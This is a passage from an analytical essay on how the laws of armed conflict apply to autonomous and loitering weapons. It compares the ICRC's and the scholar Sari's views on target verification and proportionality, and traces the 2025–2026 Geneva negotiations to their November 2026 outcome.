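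This creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make the legal assessments, and they must finish before activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because part of the check always remains to be done after activation. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept a similar conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari chooses the alternative, which is to let the weapon do part of the check. He argues that Article 57 places the duty on people but does not forbid them to use a machine to carry it out. People must still check the target themselves where doing so is feasible and more reliable than using the machine.

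The dilemma leaves out launches into an area that people have already checked. Suppose a patrol aircraft has just searched a stretch of ocean and found only four vessels, all enemy warships. A crew that then launches a search weapon does not know which ship it will hit, but people have verified all four before launch, and that is enough unless another vessel arrives. Sari could answer that the crew has chosen a specific group, so the weapon no longer counts as autonomous under sub-paragraph 1A. He would be right about the classification, but the dispute would then be mainly about launches into areas nobody has checked.

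As Sari says, part of the check in those launches remains after activation, but this continuing duty protects people only if a person or a machine can perform it. A Harpy out of contact applies a library and a threshold that people fixed beforehand. Before launch, the crew still has to decide whether these will be good enough for the particular district and hours, which is close to the assessment the ICRC demands. The ICRC also thinks that a user's duties continue after activation. It points to a separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and it wants weapons that let a person monitor them and switch them off in time.

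The ICRC and Sari still disagree about whether a user may launch a weapon when nobody can predict well enough what it will find. The ICRC would forbid the launch. Sari would allow it if the weapon can perform the rest of the check to the standard the law sets for people, and if the military benefit outweighs the likely harm. Recognition software that loses much of its accuracy under camouflage is far from meeting that standard for lorries, but it may be close for warships on an open sea.

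### Dividing the check between crew and weapon

Sari applies his four parts to the radar-hunting Harpy and to his hypothetical weapon based on the SPICE-250. The hypothetical weapon searches for several kinds of vehicle and ranks what it finds.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | Sari's hypothetical weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon picks up transmissions in the area | People build the target profiles; the weapon's camera examines objects in the area |
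| Judging its reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon applies that level | People set the level; the weapon applies it to features it has learned |
| Legal classification | People decide that hostile radars are military objectives | People approve each category of target |
| Confirming the individual object | The weapon, from the radar signal | The weapon, from learned features; it then tracks the object until impact |

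He considers the Harpy's share modest. It confirms its target by the hostile transmission that defines the category, then strikes at once. The hypothetical weapon confirms its target less directly, through stand-ins such as shape, and must keep track of the right vehicle between choosing it and hitting it. If it could also adjust its own profiles or thresholds while learning, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

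This is a useful way to see what a crew hands over, but it makes the Harpy's task look easier than it is. A transmission may not reveal whose radar it came from, as in the strike near Najaf, so if both armies use the same model, the library cannot distinguish one army's radars from the other's.

Legal classification is also less complete before launch than the table suggests. Sari himself explains that the attacker first verifies that the object is a military objective, and then that no other rule of the protocol prohibits attacking it. People can settle the first point for hostile radars as a class, but the second may depend on the individual radar, for instance if it stands on the roof of a working hospital that the crew does not know about.

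### Weighing civilian harm before the target is known

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to" the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the advantage and the harm depend on the target. Destroying a modern radar just before an air raid brings a greater advantage than destroying an old one at an empty depot, and a strike in a field endangers fewer people than one in a street.

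Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once someone or something has chosen the actual target. With a search-after-launch weapon, this happens after activation. Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar he cites, thinks planners can settle the proportionality calculation in advance only for weapons that fly pre-planned missions and do not loiter. The ICRC requires the user to assess every possible strike at activation, including indirect harm such as the effects of damaging a city's vital infrastructure.

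In a hypothetical case, a Harpy's search area contains ten places where an enemy radar is equally likely to switch on. Nine are in open fields, and the tenth is beside a school, where a strike would probably kill 30 people. Averaged over the ten places, the expected harm is three deaths per launch, which a commander might judge not excessive for an important radar. Under the ICRC's approach, the average doesn't matter. If the strike beside the school would be unlawful, the planner has to exclude the school from the search area, launch when the building is empty or choose another weapon.

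The ICRC's position is stronger on this point. A crew firing at a known radar beside a school could not defend the strike by pointing to nine other radars in fields, and it would be odd if not knowing which radar it would hit gave the crew that defence. The ICRC does let planners consider a wider operation when they assess military advantage. If several munitions attack radars to clear the way for an air raid, the advantage of each strike includes its contribution to the raid.

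Sari's reading of the rule seems too narrow, since the prohibition covers launching an attack that "may be expected" to do excessive harm, and people can expect harm before they know exactly where it will fall. He does insist, however, that those who launch are not excused from the rule, and he gives three ways to comply:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a person, who weighs the harm before the strike. This needs a datalink and slows the attack.
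- The weapon weighs the harm itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply, and that current AI cannot make the judgements of context and value it involves.
- Programmers make the weapon break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the technology but severely limits what the weapon can do, and it is difficult to avoid every risk to civilian property.

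A Harpy without a datalink can do none of these, because its receiver detects only radar signals. If Sari's analysis is right, a crew could lawfully use such a weapon only where it has good grounds before launch to think the problem will not arise, such as over open sea or empty desert. Sari rejects the ICRC's focus on activation, but for this weapon his argument leads to much the same restriction.

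The rules on precautions also cover the choice of weapon. According to the ICRC, if another feasible weapon would let a person intervene before the strike or warn civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. An armed force that can find the radar first and fire at it individually may therefore have to do so. The danger to its aircrews affects whether this is feasible, but is not decisive.

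### Which limit reduces which uncertainty

Most of the limits that the ICRC and others propose make an assessment before launch more reliable. Each reduces a particular uncertainty but leaves others.

| Limit | What people can predict better | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Whether an object that fits the profile will still be a military objective when the weapon strikes | Which object the weapon hits, who is nearby and whether the match is false |
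| Search area | Where a strike may occur and how many lookalikes the weapon may meet | What enters the area after the last look |
| Duration | How far conditions can change before a strike | Sudden changes, such as a surrender |
| Number of strikes | How often the weapon can repeat an error | Whether the first strike is right |
| Setting without civilians | Whether a strike or a false match can harm civilians | Whether the area is really empty |
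| Supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | Whether someone can respond to a change | Whether that person notices in time and the link works |

Limits on search time and search area work best together. A munition that searches a busy street only briefly may still hit a bus, and a small area that looked empty in the morning may hold a market by noon.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked for two additions to the Geneva text. One would limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. Earlier drafts, including the one from December 2025, contained this limit, but the latest draft left it out. The other would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profiles represent people.

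The argument for the ban is that a person's legal status can change within seconds, and the signs of the change are ambiguous. The ICRC's longer position paper describes a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another preparing to shoulder one. Their movements may look alike to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle ones is a precedent for the ban.

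The ban would cover the quadcopters in the reported test near Bakhmut, which had instructions to attack everything they met. Neither the ban nor the limit to objects that are military by nature would protect a tank crew trying to surrender, because the weapon's profile describes the tank. Planners would still need to keep the weapon's search short or have a person watch, and neither is certain to help.

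The ICRC also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. It says armed forces already use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent, and that operators supervise almost all of them in real time. This suggests the limits are workable, at least for guns that defend ships against missiles. The evidence is weaker for long-range loitering munitions, which the ICRC describes as part of a trend away from these restraints.

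### Paragraphs 11 and 12 and the American rule

The Geneva draft of June 2026 is more flexible. Under paragraph 11, armed forces "must only" use autonomous weapons in accordance with the law of armed conflict, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. An earlier version had "may only". The paragraph confirms existing duties but does not explain how a crew that does not know the target can meet them.

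Paragraph 12 goes a little further and calls for human judgement and control so that users comply with the law, but adds that this does not mean constant, direct control. The appropriate level depends on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do. Sub-paragraph 12A calls for a responsible chain of command and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that the quoted phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out every part of it. The draft therefore leaves his dispute with the ICRC unresolved.

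Under the December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, states should also make sure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Sari reports that its implementing measures became sub-paragraphs 12A to 12D in June. The December text sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so a state could comply with either a loose or a strict limit.

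American policy, in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, already requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This protects against a munition that strays over a border or keeps searching after its mission has ended, but it does not limit what the commander may intend. A nine-hour search of a whole district meets the requirement if the commander intended it, although other parts of the directive and the law of armed conflict still apply.

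### Judgement or fixed limits

States that prefer "appropriate human judgment" to fixed limits have a reasonable case. Russia, the United States and others argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm apply to every weapon, and a commander must apply them to the circumstances of each attack.

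The arithmetic of search areas partly supports them. In the invented examples, searching 1 square kilometre of a town was far riskier than searching 100 square kilometres of open sea. A treaty that allowed 10 square kilometres everywhere would permit the town search but prohibit the safer one at sea. A limit on hours has the same defect, because much more can change in an hour at a railway bridge than in mid-ocean.

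A ban on targets that are military only through their use would also rule out some lawful targets, such as an army lorry full of ammunition, which a drone might one day recognize reliably from the way soldiers load it. Sari warns that rules written for today's technology may soon be outdated. He also argues that requiring a person to approve every strike could slow an attack until its military advantage disappears, sometimes with little benefit to civilians.

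A standard of appropriate judgement gives a crew little help before launch. It also gives investigators little to measure afterwards, since a commander who launched into a busy town can say that the judgement seemed appropriate at the time. Several delegations in Geneva objected that context-appropriate judgement and control is too vague and that states understand it differently. Sari supports the principle but thinks it will remain "an empty shell" until states explain which tasks a machine may perform and under what conditions.

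The choice is also less stark than the debate suggests, because the ICRC would let limits on area and duration depend on the situation. Its firm rules concern what the weapon may attack and whether civilians are present. A workable compromise would keep a few firm rules for cases where advance assessment is least reliable, above all attacks on people. It would also require commanders to set an area and a time limit for every launch and record them with their reasons. Investigators could then compare those reasons with what the commander knew.

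### The outcome in Geneva

The expert group's chair circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. By then, paragraph 12 had become paragraph 36, and its wording was still changing. According to the UN transcript of the final session, Greece said it preferred the original text but could accept "control and human judgment", because the new version made clear that humans exercise the control.

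More than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations by the time it adopted its report in September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A joint statement a year earlier had represented 42 states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the group's report understated its progress but was a good enough starting point.

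Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the September report "heavily watered-down", so the group is unlikely to have accepted the ICRC's two additions. He also describes the treaty's November review conference in detail. He favours binding rules and criticises the outcome, but he is specific about how the text changed.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Supporters then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and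 restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer included either, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The instrument may or may not be binding, and any single state can block it because the conference works by consensus. The mandate does not commit states to any of the limits on targets, area, duration or setting. For now, a crew preparing to launch a search-after-launch weapon has to rely on the 1977 duty to do everything feasible, its own country's manual and whatever limits its commander sets.
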